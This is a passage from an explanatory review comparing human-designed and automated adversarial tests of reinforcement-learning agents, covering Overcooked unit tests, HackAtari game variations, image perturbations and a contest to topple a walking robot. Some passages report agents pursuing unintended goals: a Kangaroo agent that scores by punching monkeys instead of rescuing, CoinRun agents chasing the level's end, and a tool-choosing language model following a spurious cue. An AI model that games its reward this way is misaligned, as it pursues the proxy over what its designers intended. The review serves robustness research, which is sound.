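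Knott and colleagues took a related idea from software engineering, where a unit test checks one small piece of a program's behaviour. Each of their tests sets up a situation in Overcooked in which any person could see what the agent should do, and the agent passes if it does so within a time limit. They divided the tests into three groups:

- unusual states, such as counters covered in objects;
- unusual partners, such as one who insists on delivering a soup while the agent is in the way;
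- partners whom the agent can recognise only by remembering what they have done, such as one who has stopped playing.

A developer can use the scores for each group to see which ability an agent lacks and to find improvements that don't raise the average reward. When Knott and colleagues trained agents from a wider range of starting states, the agents did better on the tests but earned less reward on average. A developer who looked only at the reward would have rejected the change. None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Higher scores were possible, because an agent that followed a planning procedure written by people scored 86% on the unusual states and 95% on the unusual partners.

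The objection to tests designed by people is that people test only the hypotheses they think of. There is some evidence of this from ordinary software. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compares tests written by developers with tests written by AI coding agents. For checking inputs of zero, the AI agents' tests scored 27.7% and the developers' scored 11.2%. A likely reason is that developers skip cases they consider improbable, given their understanding of the code. These figures do not transfer directly to reinforcement learning, but the same habit could do more harm there, because a trained agent can fail in situations that look too trivial to check.

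Knott and colleagues accept that nobody could list every unusual situation in a game like Overcooked. They added situations after watching their agents and playing with them, and they ran each one in several slightly different layouts because a learned agent's behaviour can depend on details that seem irrelevant. However, they discarded situations in which the right behaviour was unclear. These were fairly rare, but the test scores don't measure how agents behave in them.

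### Knowledge

People should find failures in fewer trials than a learning algorithm because they already understand shapes, forces and strategy, which helps them predict which disturbances will be harmful. A learning algorithm usually has to discover the effects of disturbances by trial and error.

Duan and colleagues tested a version of this argument with a simulated robot arm that picks up objects. They recruited 25 volunteers, five for each of five objects. Once the robot had gripped the object, the volunteer tried to pull it away by pressing a key that applied a fixed force in one of six directions. The robot learned from every attempt, so the study measured how useful the disturbances were for training rather than how many failures each tester could find in an agent that was no longer learning. For comparison, Duan and colleagues trained one robot with no adversary and another against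 a simulated adversary, a neural network that learned which pulls succeeded.

Some volunteers benefited from what they already knew. One pulled a T-shaped object outwards and dislodged it on the first attempt, whereas the simulated adversary wasted attempts on pulls that could not dislodge a stick. Even so, the robots trained against people did not differ significantly from those trained against the simulated adversary. In tests with random pulls, the robots trained against people kept hold of the stick in 67% of trials on average, compared with 54% for those trained against the simulated adversary. For the T-shaped object, the averages were 47% and 54%. The experiment was not a demanding test of human knowledge, because with only six possible pulls an algorithm can quickly learn what a person knows in advance.

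The objection is that an algorithm can make up for its lack of prior knowledge through training. In contests between simulated humanoid robots, Gleave trained adversaries that reliably beat most of their opponents after about 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the opponents' own training. In a penalty shootout, the adversarial goalkeeper never stood up or touched the kicker, but its body positions led the kicker to make bad moves.

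Gleave points out that this weakness would be hard to find by hand because the adversaries do not look like difficult opponents. A tester who understands football would have little reason to try defending a goal by lying down. Such knowledge helps testers find failures with an obvious physical or strategic cause, but it can lead them away from failures peculiar to a trained network.

### Access

Gradient attacks require the agent's weights, which testers often lack, for instance because another company owns the agent. People need only black-box access to design tests, so they can still test these agents.

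The objection is that many automated attacks do not need the agent's weights either. Gleave's adversary learns by playing against the agent. The search by Uesato and colleagues needs only a record of which training episodes failed and the ability to run the agent. Zolfagharian and colleagues argue that testers often have an agent's training data even without access to its internals.

Less access can still make a search much less efficient. *DreamTest* compares several testing methods, each limited to 50 simulator runs. Its own method learns from detailed training logs and searches with a learned imitation of the agent and its environment. The best versions of this method found an average of 14.5 new failures in a parking task and 12.2 in a driving task called DonkeyCar. MDPFuzz, an automated method that uses no logs and runs every candidate in the simulator, found fewer than one in each task,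 as did random testing. The argument from access is therefore strongest when a tester has no training logs and can do only a few runs, as with another company's physical robot. No people took part in the comparison, so it does not show how many failures a person would have found in 50 runs.

### Readability

Developers can repair a weakness more easily if they can describe what triggers it. A person who has chosen a disturbance can usually describe it, for example as a push from the left during a right turn. A list of several thousand pixel changes helps a developer much less. On this view, failures found by people are more likely to lead to repairs.

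A description of the disturbance may still not identify the cause of a failure. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that the effect of an attack may take several steps to appear. If a robot falls after the third of three shoves, the first may have caused the fall, and the tester would have to repeat the trial without that shove to find out.

The objection is that people can sometimes explain failures found by algorithms as well. Zolfagharian and colleagues did this for Cart Pole, the pole-balancing exercise, in three steps:

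- They grouped together states in which the agent gave each possible action nearly the same value.
- They trained a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions, to separate failed episodes from successful ones according to which groups of states appeared in them.
- They looked up the typical cart position and pole angle in each group that the tree used.

One of the resulting rules describes episodes in which the cart is close to the right edge of the track and the pole leans strongly to the right. To catch the pole, the agent has to push the cart further right, which takes it over the edge. The rule also requires that the agent never passes through a state with the cart further from the edge and the pole closer to upright, because it could have recovered from there. Across repeated searches, the trees had a median precision of 98.75%, meaning that nearly all the episodes they classed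 as failures were failures.

Cart Pole is unusually easy to describe, since its state consists of four numbers, and Zolfagharian and colleagues left it to later work to test whether engineers can use such rules. In a more complicated environment, Gleave replaced the losing robot's observations of its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. The robot then lost more often to normal opponents but did far better against the adversary. The adversary must therefore have been winning through what the other robot observed, and not by physical interference. The argument from meaning recommends controlled changes of this kind, and Gleave used one to study a failure that an algorithm had found.

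### Why rare failures escape a small number of trials

The main argument against relying on people is that they can carry out few trials, while the disturbances that cause failure may be rare among a very large number of possibilities. If a tester pushes a robot ten times in a row and chooses one of six directions each time, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible sequences. A thousand trials cover less than 0.002% of them, even ignoring differences in force and timing.

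Knott and colleagues ran into this problem when they first tested their Overcooked agents with human partners. People's play varied so much that the researchers would have needed huge samples to learn anything clear about robustness. They also note that a situation can be too rare to appear in any reasonable study but still be likely to occur once enough people are using the agent.

It takes roughly 3/ε trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is below ε, so a tester who completes 1,000 such trials can put the rate below about 0.3%. This holds only if the trials are independent, and only for disturbances chosen in the same way as those in the test. People's trials are rarely independent, since a tester may repeat a favourite push, get tired or change tactics after a near miss. A different tester might also choose a different mixture of disturbances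 and find a different failure rate.

The bound does not measure the worst case. One sequence of pushes might knock the robot over every time, but the tester might choose it only once in 100,000 trials. The tester would then have a 99% chance of never trying it in 1,000 trials. The failure rate for this tester's disturbances would be well under 0.3%, even though an adversary who knew the sequence could topple the robot at will.

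Human testers aim at what they think are weak points instead of choosing tests at random, so they may find a failure much sooner than these numbers suggest. That is a good reason to use them to find failures, but it does not help interpret a search that finds none, because nobody can calculate how likely that search was to succeed.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Random automated testing also has difficulty finding rare failures. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues showed how much better a program could find failures by choosing tests likely to cause them. They used two simulated tasks, driving a car around a track without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid robot on its feet. Each test was a track shape for the car or a starting pose for the robot.

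Their method trains a neural network to predict the probability that the agent will fail a given test. If the finished agent is good, it fails too rarely for its failures alone to provide enough training data. The humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes, and its entire training had taken only about 300,000.

Uesato and colleagues therefore used the training records, in which earlier, weaker versions of the agent had failed much more often. They left out the beginning of training, when the agent failed at nearly everything. The network learned to predict whether the agent had failed in each remaining episode, given the track or pose, the stage of training and the amount of random variation in the agent's actions.

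To search for a failure, the program draws 1,000 random tracks, or 10,000 random poses, and uses the network to predict how likely the agent is to fail on each. It then runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted probability. If the agent succeeds, the program draws a new set. The figures below are medians over five agents.

| Task | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
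| Driving | 1,000 episodes, 2.7 hours | 5 episodes, 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes, 77 hours | 33 episodes, 6 minutes |

These are expected times to a first failure and exclude the time needed to train the predictor. With training time included, the predictor was still 27 times as fast as random testing on the driving task and 61 times as fast on the humanoid task. This comparison does not show that the method would beat a person who looked for difficult corners.

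A program that searches for failures can also estimate the agent's ordinary failure rate. If the program chooses a certain kind of track ten times as often as random sampling would, each failure on such a track counts as one tenth of a failure. For the driving task, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 episodes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 for random testing. A human tester's results do not allow this correction, because nobody knows how likely the tester was to choose each disturbance.

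The method assumes that the finished agent fails in the same kinds of situation as its weaker versions, only less often. If so, the predictor can badly overestimate the failure rate and still rank the tests correctly. But if the finished agent has overcome its old weaknesses and acquired new ones, the predictor directs the search toward problems the agent has already solved, so the result may be misleadingly reassuring.

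*DreamTest*, a later paper, shows that training records do become outdated. When its researchers repeated recorded episodes with the finished agents, the outcome changed in 2.0% of cases for parking, 7.9% for a humanoid and 10.0% for DonkeyCar, although some of these changes may be due to chance. Even a small percentage can matter because failures are rare. For parking, 71 recorded failures became successes and 20 successes became failures, which reduced the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%.

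Finding failures with a predictor also requires a good search. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* applies the 2018 method to another humanoid task, in which 47 continuous numbers describe the starting position. The method found an average of about one failure in 100 tests, roughly the same as random testing. It chooses the best of many random candidates, which works poorly in such a large space because there may be no harmful candidate among them. A search that used the same type of predictor but adjusted the most influential numbers step by step found three or four failures in 100 tests.

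### Conditions for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of tests designed by people and by algorithms must use the same saved version of the agent. Uesato and colleagues found that failure rates did not fall steadily during training, so a later version can be less reliable than an earlier one.

The person and the algorithm also need the same entry points and the same perturbation budget. A person with six keys and an algorithm that can push any part of a robot with any force are running different tests. Both should also have the same information. If the algorithm learns from training logs, the person should be able to study recordings of the training. The report of the results should state how much practice each had.

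Methods that run the same number of tests can take very different amounts of time. In the DonkeyCar experiments in *DreamTest*, one search method took 30 to 40 hours to choose and run 50 tests, while another took under about half an hour. Preparation time also counts, and the 1.1 minutes in the driving experiment by Uesato and colleagues rises to about six when training the predictor is included. A comparison can limit either the number of runs or the total time, depending on which is scarcer in practice, but it should report both.

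The result may also depend on how researchers measure success. The time to a first failure suits a developer who wants to know whether an agent is ready for release. Severity, such as the lowest return or the speed of a collision, matters more when some failures are much worse than others. The number of distinct failures is useful for repairs, but counting them requires a rule for when two failures are the same. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, one search found 27 failures in the parking task and another found 13. When the researchers grouped the failing configurations by similarity, the first search covered 55% of the groups and the second covered all of them.

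Repeated failures can distort the count even more. In one set of DonkeyCar tests in *DreamTest*, an average of 36.8 out of 50 tests ended in failure, but 33 of these were exact copies of failures in the training log. Nearly all of the remaining 3.8 showed the same behaviour.

Chance can also produce an apparent weakness, particularly if researchers choose which weakness to report after seeing the results. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar problem with agents based on language models. One way of organising an agent's work seemed 3.75 percentage points better than the standard way on 40 tasks, but the advantage disappeared on 40 others. Researchers who compare human and automated tests should therefore confirm their findings in new trials.

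Tests designed by people also need enough testers. In the study by Duan and colleagues, five people trained robots on the same T-shaped object, and the robots' success rates after a random pull ranged from 28% to 62%. With only one tester, the study could have found people either better or worse than the simulated adversary, whose robot scored 54%.

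## Experiments with task variations designed by people

In 2025, Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games. For 15 of the games, they also had people play one altered version. Most of the alterations should have made the game easier, and people generally scored higher on the altered versions. Most agents scored lower, and some did no better than random play. Results like this can reveal what an agent relies on, as in Pong.

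### The frozen paddle in Pong

HackAtari, software by Blüml and colleagues, changes Atari games by editing their memory, because the games' source code is not public. Each memory cell holds a number, such as the height of a paddle. Once a person has worked out what a cell does, a short program can overwrite it at every step. HackAtari includes more than 200 variations of over 30 games.

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent moves its paddle down if the ball is below it and up if the ball is above it. As *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) notes, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle are therefore almost perfectly correlated, so an agent can locate the ball from either one. Both methods earn nearly the same reward, so training does little to make the agent rely on the ball itself.

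The variation called LazyEnemy breaks this correlation:

- The software reads the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed. A positive number means that the ball is moving towards the agent.
- While the number is positive, the software keeps overwriting the opponent's height with its previous value, so the paddle stays still.
- When the agent returns the ball, the overwriting stops and the opponent moves normally again.

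Suppose the opponent hits the ball from the top of the screen and it travels diagonally to the bottom. In the ordinary game the opponent's paddle follows the ball down, but in LazyEnemy the paddle stays at the top, so an agent that judges the ball's height from the opponent's paddle waits in the wrong place. An agent that watches the ball should do at least as well as before, because the opponent has less time to get into position for the next shot.

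Pong scores run from −21, for losing every point, to 21. An agent trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, scored 18 in the ordinary game and −15 in LazyEnemy. A deep Q-network fell from 19 to −15, and three related types of agent ended between −13 and −18. IMPALA, an agent trained on many copies of the game in parallel, fell only from 9 to 6. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its training method made it more resilient, but they did not test this.

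Saliency maps would not have exposed the shortcut. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), maps of Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a player trying to hit the ball past an opponent. Yet an agent with such a map could not return the ball when the researchers hid the opponent. The map correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered to the agent, but not how the agent used it.

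### Why the altered games should be easier

Researchers already knew that Atari agents did badly on harder versions of their games. People also do worse when a game gets harder, so this finding is weak evidence about how the agents play. If an agent does worse on an easier version, difficulty cannot explain the drop.

Someone still has to show that the altered game is easier. Sometimes this seems obvious from the rules, as when HackAtari removes every enemy, but Blüml and colleagues also checked how well people do on the variation (the human reference performance).

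To compare players and agents, they calculate a performance change:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

M is the score on the original game and M′ is the score on the variation. R and R′ are the corresponding scores of a program that presses buttons at random. Subtracting the program's scores adjusts for variations that make points easier or harder to get.

Random play scores about −20.6 in both the original Pong and the LazyEnemy version. The PPO agent scored 38.6 points above random play in the original and 5.6 above it in LazyEnemy, a change of −85% in its margin over random play. By the same measure, the human players improved by 55%, with scores of −15.2 and then −12.2, and IMPALA declined by 10%, losing about three points. Each percentage is relative to the player's margin in the original game, so the same change in points gives a larger percentage for a weaker player.

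### What the agents and the people scored

The agents had trained only on the original games, and most agents had trained for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. Blüml and colleagues then ran each agent for 30 episodes on each original game and each variation. There were one to four variations per game and 32 in total.

The researchers recruited the human players online and assigned each to a single game. A player practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original game for 15 minutes, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. Players received £7 and up to £3 more for high scores. The researchers avoided professional gamers, who might do well on any game without adapting what they had just learned.

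The number of players is unclear. Blüml and colleagues report that 160 people finished and that 128 remained after they excluded those who stopped playing or had technical problems. Elsewhere they give the number as 134, with at least eight per game.

The table gives scores on the original game, followed by scores on the variation. The scores are based on the middle half of the results to limit the effect of unusual games.

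| Game and variation | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, different character | 115 → 360 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix, different character | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| BankHeist, two constant pursuers | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Bowling, two pins only | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |
| Boxing, red player | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
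| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway, stopped cars | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, stationary ice | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| MsPacman, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong, LazyEnemy | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid, restricted firing | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
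| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| StarGunner, no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games. After adjusting for random play, their scores fell by about 5% on BankHeist, where police cars chase the player constantly but each robbery is worth more. Their scores fell by about 37% on MsPacman, perhaps because they were tired or had learned routes that did not suit the new maze. PPO's score fell by 98% on the same maze.

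PPO outscored the human players on 12 of the original games. On the variations, it outscored them only on Space Invaders and StarGunner, and scored about the same as they did on Boxing.

IMPALA was the most resilient of the deep agents, which learn directly from the screen image, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Nine of these losses are obvious from the raw scores. The tenth appears to be Bowling, where IMPALA's raw score rose but random play did even better, scoring about 90 with only two pins.

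### Limits of the comparison

Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variations that people also played partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results cannot show how often agents fail on easier games in general. PPO's raw score rose in only one of those 15 variations, but in five of the 17 that people did not play.

In Freeway, the results depended heavily on the choice of variation. When all the cars were stopped, PPO dropped from 31 crossings to 8. A second variation also stops all the cars, apparently at the edge of the road, and there PPO improved to 39. IMPALA did better in the first variation, with 35 crossings, than in the second, with 11. Each agent handled stationary cars well in one variation and badly in the other, so where the cars stopped must have mattered. The comparison with people included only the first variation.

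The human scores also have several weaknesses:

- Everyone played the original first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A control group that played the original twice would have shown how much.
- Fatigue works in the other direction. Most MsPacman players were already getting worse between the practice period and the first scored session.
- Players may have known what to expect. The sample instructions for Freeway state that all the cars have stopped, whereas the agents received no warning.
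- With so few players per game, the averages are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for the original and the variation are clearly separate in only six games: Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest.

These problems matter less when the difference between people and agents is very large. In Breakout, people's scores stayed about the same with a red paddle and ball, while PPO's fell from 391 to 4. Practice can hardly explain that difference.

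People also have knowledge that the agents had no chance to acquire. A person whose boxer turns red assumes that it is still the same boxer. An agent that has only seen one colour of boxer has no evidence that colour is irrelevant. The comparison shows that the agents lack something people have, but not whether the cause is a poor learning method or a lack of varied experience.

Some variations also remove the agent's source of points. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to rescue a baby kangaroo but can also score by punching monkeys. When HackAtari removed the monkeys and falling coconuts, PPO's score dropped from 13,525 to 0. Blüml and colleagues say that agents in this game prioritize killing enemies over the rescue. Unlike an agent that locates the ball by looking at the wrong object, this one had learned what the score rewarded, though its designers may have wanted something else.

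A drop in score on a task variation shows what an agent depends on, but not how often it would fail in normal play. LazyEnemy, for example, freezes the opponent, which never happens in ordinary Pong. The drop also does not measure the worst case, because a person tries only a few changes. The pixel noise computed by Sun, Zheng and colleagues brought a Pong agent down to −21, lower than any agent's score in LazyEnemy.

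### Agents that avoid some of the shortcuts

An obvious remedy is to give the agent information about the objects in the game instead of raw pixels. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, including one that received masks marking where the objects were. This agent scored 96 in Boxing whichever colour the player was, and it still won in LazyEnemy, scoring 12 points compared with 19 in the ordinary game. However, it made no crossings in Freeway when the cars stopped, and its score in Frostbite fell from 290 to 4 when the ice stopped moving.

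SCoBots, agents that use decision trees based on the objects and their properties, had the smallest overall drop of the agents tested, about 20%. They lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Knowing where the objects are removes the distraction of colour, but as *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* points out, it does not break the correlation between ball and paddle, so an agent with perfect coordinates can still use the wrong ones.

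In *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025) tried a different remedy. They trained an agent on the outputs of several vision networks that had already learned to process images of the game and stayed fixed while the agent learned to play. The agent averaged 13.6 in LazyEnemy, compared with −12.6 for an ordinary PPO agent. This suggests that the Pong shortcut is not an inevitable result of learning from images.

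The same design helped less when the colours changed. Piccoli and colleagues tested 25 colour combinations in Breakout. Their agent averaged about 45 points and the ordinary agent 13, whereas both types of agent scored in the hundreds with the original colours.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from largely the same group as HackAtari, rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch. This allows changes that memory editing cannot make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions the original game does not keep in memory. It also speeds up research, because a PPO agent can complete 100 million training steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. A researcher can therefore find a shortcut, alter the training and test the new agent within a day.

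Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and found that the agents performed worse on most of the variations. In several games, changing only the picture of an object was enough to defeat an agent. They did not test people on these versions. They concede that some changes may alter the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy, which makes a drop in performance hard to interpret. They recommend reporting results separately for changes to appearance, physics and rewards, and for simplified and harder versions.

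### Shortcuts in other tasks

A well-known earlier case comes from CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* recounts that when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2022, the agents headed for the end of the level instead. The agents could still find their way through a level, but they had learned the wrong goal. Both goals had earned the same reward in training, so it was impossible to tell from the training scores which one the agents were pursuing.

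*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to choose between tools. In training, factual questions came with a pair of empty answer tags and usually required a web search, while mathematics questions required a program that runs Python code. When the researchers added the tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web.

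The paper measures a shortcut by dividing the cases into groups according to the right answer and whether the misleading cue is present:

reliance on the shortcut = R_max − R_avg

R_avg is the average loss, and R_max is the average loss in the worst group. Suppose loss means the failure rate, and the cue points to the right tool in 98% of cases. An agent that follows only the cue fails 2% of the time on average. It always fails in the groups where the cue is misleading, so the gap between R_max and R_avg is 98 percentage points. A tester who changes the cue on purpose can test those groups directly instead of waiting for them to turn up.

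*Bad Habits* (2023) shows that an agent's own behaviour can also produce the correlations it then relies on. For example, an agent that always takes the same route could learn to turn left after ten steps instead of at the junction. The researchers altered the environment only to force agents onto other routes, all of which were possible and likely in the original. Such a failure is more relevant to normal use than one on LazyEnemy, because an unusual start or a random slip could put the agent on an unfamiliar route without any change to the rules.

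The unit tests that Knott and colleagues wrote for Overcooked in 2021 each check for one particular response, so a failed test directly identifies the missing behaviour. HackAtari compares scores for whole games, and a tester who sees a drop from 31 crossings to 8 still has to work out what went wrong. However, testers can write a unit test only if they know the right response in advance. They can use game scores even when nobody knows the best move, provided that the score still reflects the task.

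### Natural changes to the image

A person can also alter the image that the agent receives without changing the game itself. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested six such changes on Atari agents: brightness and contrast, blur, rotation, a shift of a few pixels, a change of perspective, and compression artifacts. A person chose these changes and their strength, but a formula applied them to every frame, regardless of what the agent was doing.

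For brightness and contrast, the formula is

new pixel = α × old pixel + β

In Pong, α was 1.7 and β was 40, so a pixel with a value of 100 on a scale from 0 to 255 became 210.

Korkmaz compared these changes with an automated attack that has full access to the agent and searches for the smallest change to each frame that alters the agent's preferred action. Korkmaz measured damage as the drop in score divided by the largest possible drop, so 0 means no effect and 1 means the score fell as far as it could. The results for three of the changes are below.

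| Game | Automated attack | Brightness and contrast | Blur | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| JamesBond | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| River Raid | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| TimePilot | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

In BankHeist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees removed almost all of the agent's score. These weaknesses are therefore easy to find without access to the agent's weights. The results do not show that a person can match the best algorithm, because the attack used for comparison aims for a small change to the image and does not plan ahead to lower the return. The strength of the changes also varied between games (the rotation in TimePilot was 5 degrees), so they probably had to be adjusted somewhat for each game.

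Korkmaz describes the natural changes as imperceptible. The evidence is a similarity score calculated from the activations of an image-recognition network, which is meant to approximate human judgement. By this measure, the natural change was smaller than the automated one in 27 of 30 comparisons. But no people judged the images, and some of the settings look far from subtle. In River Raid, α was 2.4 and β was −275, which would blacken every pixel with a value below about 115.

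Korkmaz then used the same settings to test agents trained to withstand small computed changes. One training method, SA-DDQN, penalises the agent if a change of up to 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel could alter its preferred action. The other, RADIAL, has a similar aim. Blur caused damage of only 0.003 to the SA-DDQN agent in BankHeist, but about 0.98 to both the RADIAL agent and the ordinary one. Most of the other changes defeated all three agents, so those results can't be used to rank the agents' robustness.

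The difference became clear when Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes. Raising the brightness by 3.1 to 20 levels made an adversarially trained agent's performance collapse almost completely but barely affected the ordinary agent's. The ordinary agents also tolerated a wider range of contrast, rotation and compression. Training against small computed noise can therefore make an agent less tolerant of natural changes. This is consistent with the aim of SA-DDQN, which covers changes of one brightness level per pixel, not three. But a developer who tested only with small noise would choose the adversarially trained agent, which fails when the picture gets slightly brighter.

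An earlier paper, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), suggests a possible reason. Korkmaz calculated the smallest changes that altered the actions of ordinary and SA-DDQN agents in three games, and separated those changes into fine and coarse patterns. The changes that worked against the SA-DDQN agents contained more coarse patterns, in which brightness varies slowly across the image. A uniform increase in brightness is the coarsest pattern possible, so the 2023 result fits this explanation, although three games are not enough to establish it.

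In the same paper, Korkmaz blacked out one pixel at a time and recorded how much this lowered the estimated value of the agent's choice. Adversarial training had removed some of the sensitive areas and created others. In the game RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was most sensitive to a part of the screen that its character can never enter.

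## Experiments in which people and learned adversaries disturb the same robot

In 2024, Shi and colleagues asked 100 people to knock over a simulated walking robot and trained an adversary to do the same. Three people succeeded, and the adversary did so in about a third of the time the fastest person needed. The adversary had far more practice, but few robot experiments compare people and learned adversaries so directly.

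### The volunteer challenge

The robot was a four-legged ANYmal running the simple policy with 48 inputs, under a constant command to walk forward at 0.4 metres per second. The volunteers all had a background in robotics. Using joysticks, they could push the robot's trunk with up to 100 newtons forwards or backwards and up to 100 newtons to either side. For a robot of 50 kilograms, 100 newtons is about a fifth of its weight. They could also command sideways speeds of up to 0.5 metres per second and turning speeds of up to 0.5 radians (29 degrees) per second.

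Each volunteer learned the controls and then had five minutes to make the robot fall. Shi and colleagues trained an adversary with the same options but limited it in two ways. The volunteers saw the robot only on a screen, so the adversary received no readings from the joints. People can't move a joystick back and forth quickly, so the adversary could change its output only five times a second.

The table compares the three successful volunteers with the adversary. The roll speed shows how fast the robot was tipping sideways as it fell.

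| Attacker | Average time until the fall | Average roll speed in the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer 1 | 4.0 s | 1.77 rad/s |
| Volunteer 2 | 5.8 s | 1.53 rad/s |
| Volunteer 3 | 11.5 s | 2.80 rad/s |
| Learned adversary | 1.38 s | 5.04 rad/s |

The adversary, producing five outputs a second, made the robot fall with about seven settings of its virtual joysticks. A person could in principle have entered much the same sequence, so the robot's weakness did not depend on vibrations too fast for a human hand. Even so, 97 of the 100 volunteers found no sequence that worked.

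### The adversary's objective

Shi and colleagues first trained the attacker with the usual objective, the agent's reward with the sign reversed, but it failed to make the robot fall. A robot that walks badly keeps collecting penalties, for instance for missing its commanded speed, and each penalty rewards the attacker. A fall ends the episode and stops these rewards, so the attacker learned to make the robot walk badly instead. An attacker that is good at lowering the return may therefore never cause the failure the tester cares about.

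Shi and colleagues therefore gave the adversary an objective of its own. It maximizes the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ (−aliveₜ + auxₜ) − λL

Here alive is 1 at every step until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point for each step that the robot stays up. The term aux is a weighted sum of three quantities:

- the tilt of the trunk, which grows as the robot tips away from upright;
- the squared speed at which the trunk rolls and pitches;
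- the amount by which any joint's torque exceeds its limit.

Early in training, hardly any of the adversary's pushes topple the robot, so the penalty for each step is nearly the same whatever it does. These extra rewards help it learn which pushes come closer to causing a fall. With all three, training converged after about 240 iterations. Without the tilt and speed terms it took 650, and without the torque term 720, but the adversary still learned to topple the robot. It failed to learn this when Shi and colleagues removed the penalty for each step, presumably because the adversary keeps earning rewards while the robot shakes without falling.

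The last term of the formula, λL, penalises abrupt behaviour. L limits how sharply the adversary's output can respond to a change in what it observes, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Without the penalty, the adversary tends to jump between the strongest permitted disturbances in opposite directions, which real sensor errors rarely do.

To calculate L, the program adds up the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights and takes the largest sum in each layer of the adversary's network. A layer can magnify a change in its inputs by at most that sum. Multiplying the sums for all the layers gives L, the limit for the whole network. If three layers have sums of 2, 3 and 1.5, L is 9, so when no observation changes by more than 0.01 between two steps, no output can change by more than 0.09. Training with the penalty keeps L small, so the disturbances change gradually as the robot moves.

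### How fair the contest was

The people and the adversary attacked the same policy in the same places with the same maximum forces, which meets several of the conditions for a fair comparison. But the adversary had probably practised for far longer than five minutes of simulated walking, because simulators for this kind of training usually run many robots in parallel. The 1.38 seconds measure how well it performed after all that practice, while the volunteers had only a short introduction.

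The time to a first failure, counted from the start of practice, is harder to compare. The 100 sessions total just over eight hours, or nearly three hours of testing for each successful volunteer. Shi and colleagues report the length of the adversary's training only as a number of iterations, so it is unclear whether the adversary was quicker by this measure. Volunteers might also have done much better with several hours of practice. Shi and colleagues describe the contest as a first attempt and acknowledge that they did not invite a human champion, whereas researchers have done so for Go and drone racing.

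With three successes in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of similar volunteers runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Even the upper end is low for people who understood robots and needed to make the robot fall only once.

The two measures in the table also favour the adversary, because they closely match its objective. The adversary lost points for every step before the fall and gained points for fast rolling. The volunteers were asked to make the robot fall and had no special reason to make it fall violently. The adversary's higher roll speed is therefore weak evidence that people are worse at causing severe failures. However, the average times overstate the volunteers' performance, since they include only the three who succeeded.

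The handicaps removed only part of the adversary's advantage in speed and information. It still received exact numbers for the trunk's tilt and velocity, which a volunteer had to judge from a picture. Limiting it to five outputs a second restricted how often it could act but did not give it a human reaction time. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second to respond to something on a screen, a long delay when the robot can fall in 1.38 seconds. A stricter test would delay the adversary's observations.

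The policy was deliberately simple and was not trained with random pushes. That should have made the robot easier for both the volunteers and the learned adversary to topple, which makes the volunteers' low success rate more striking. But the contest cannot show how large the gap between them would be against a good controller. Both might fail, or each might find failures that the other missed.

### Standard pushes on the same policy

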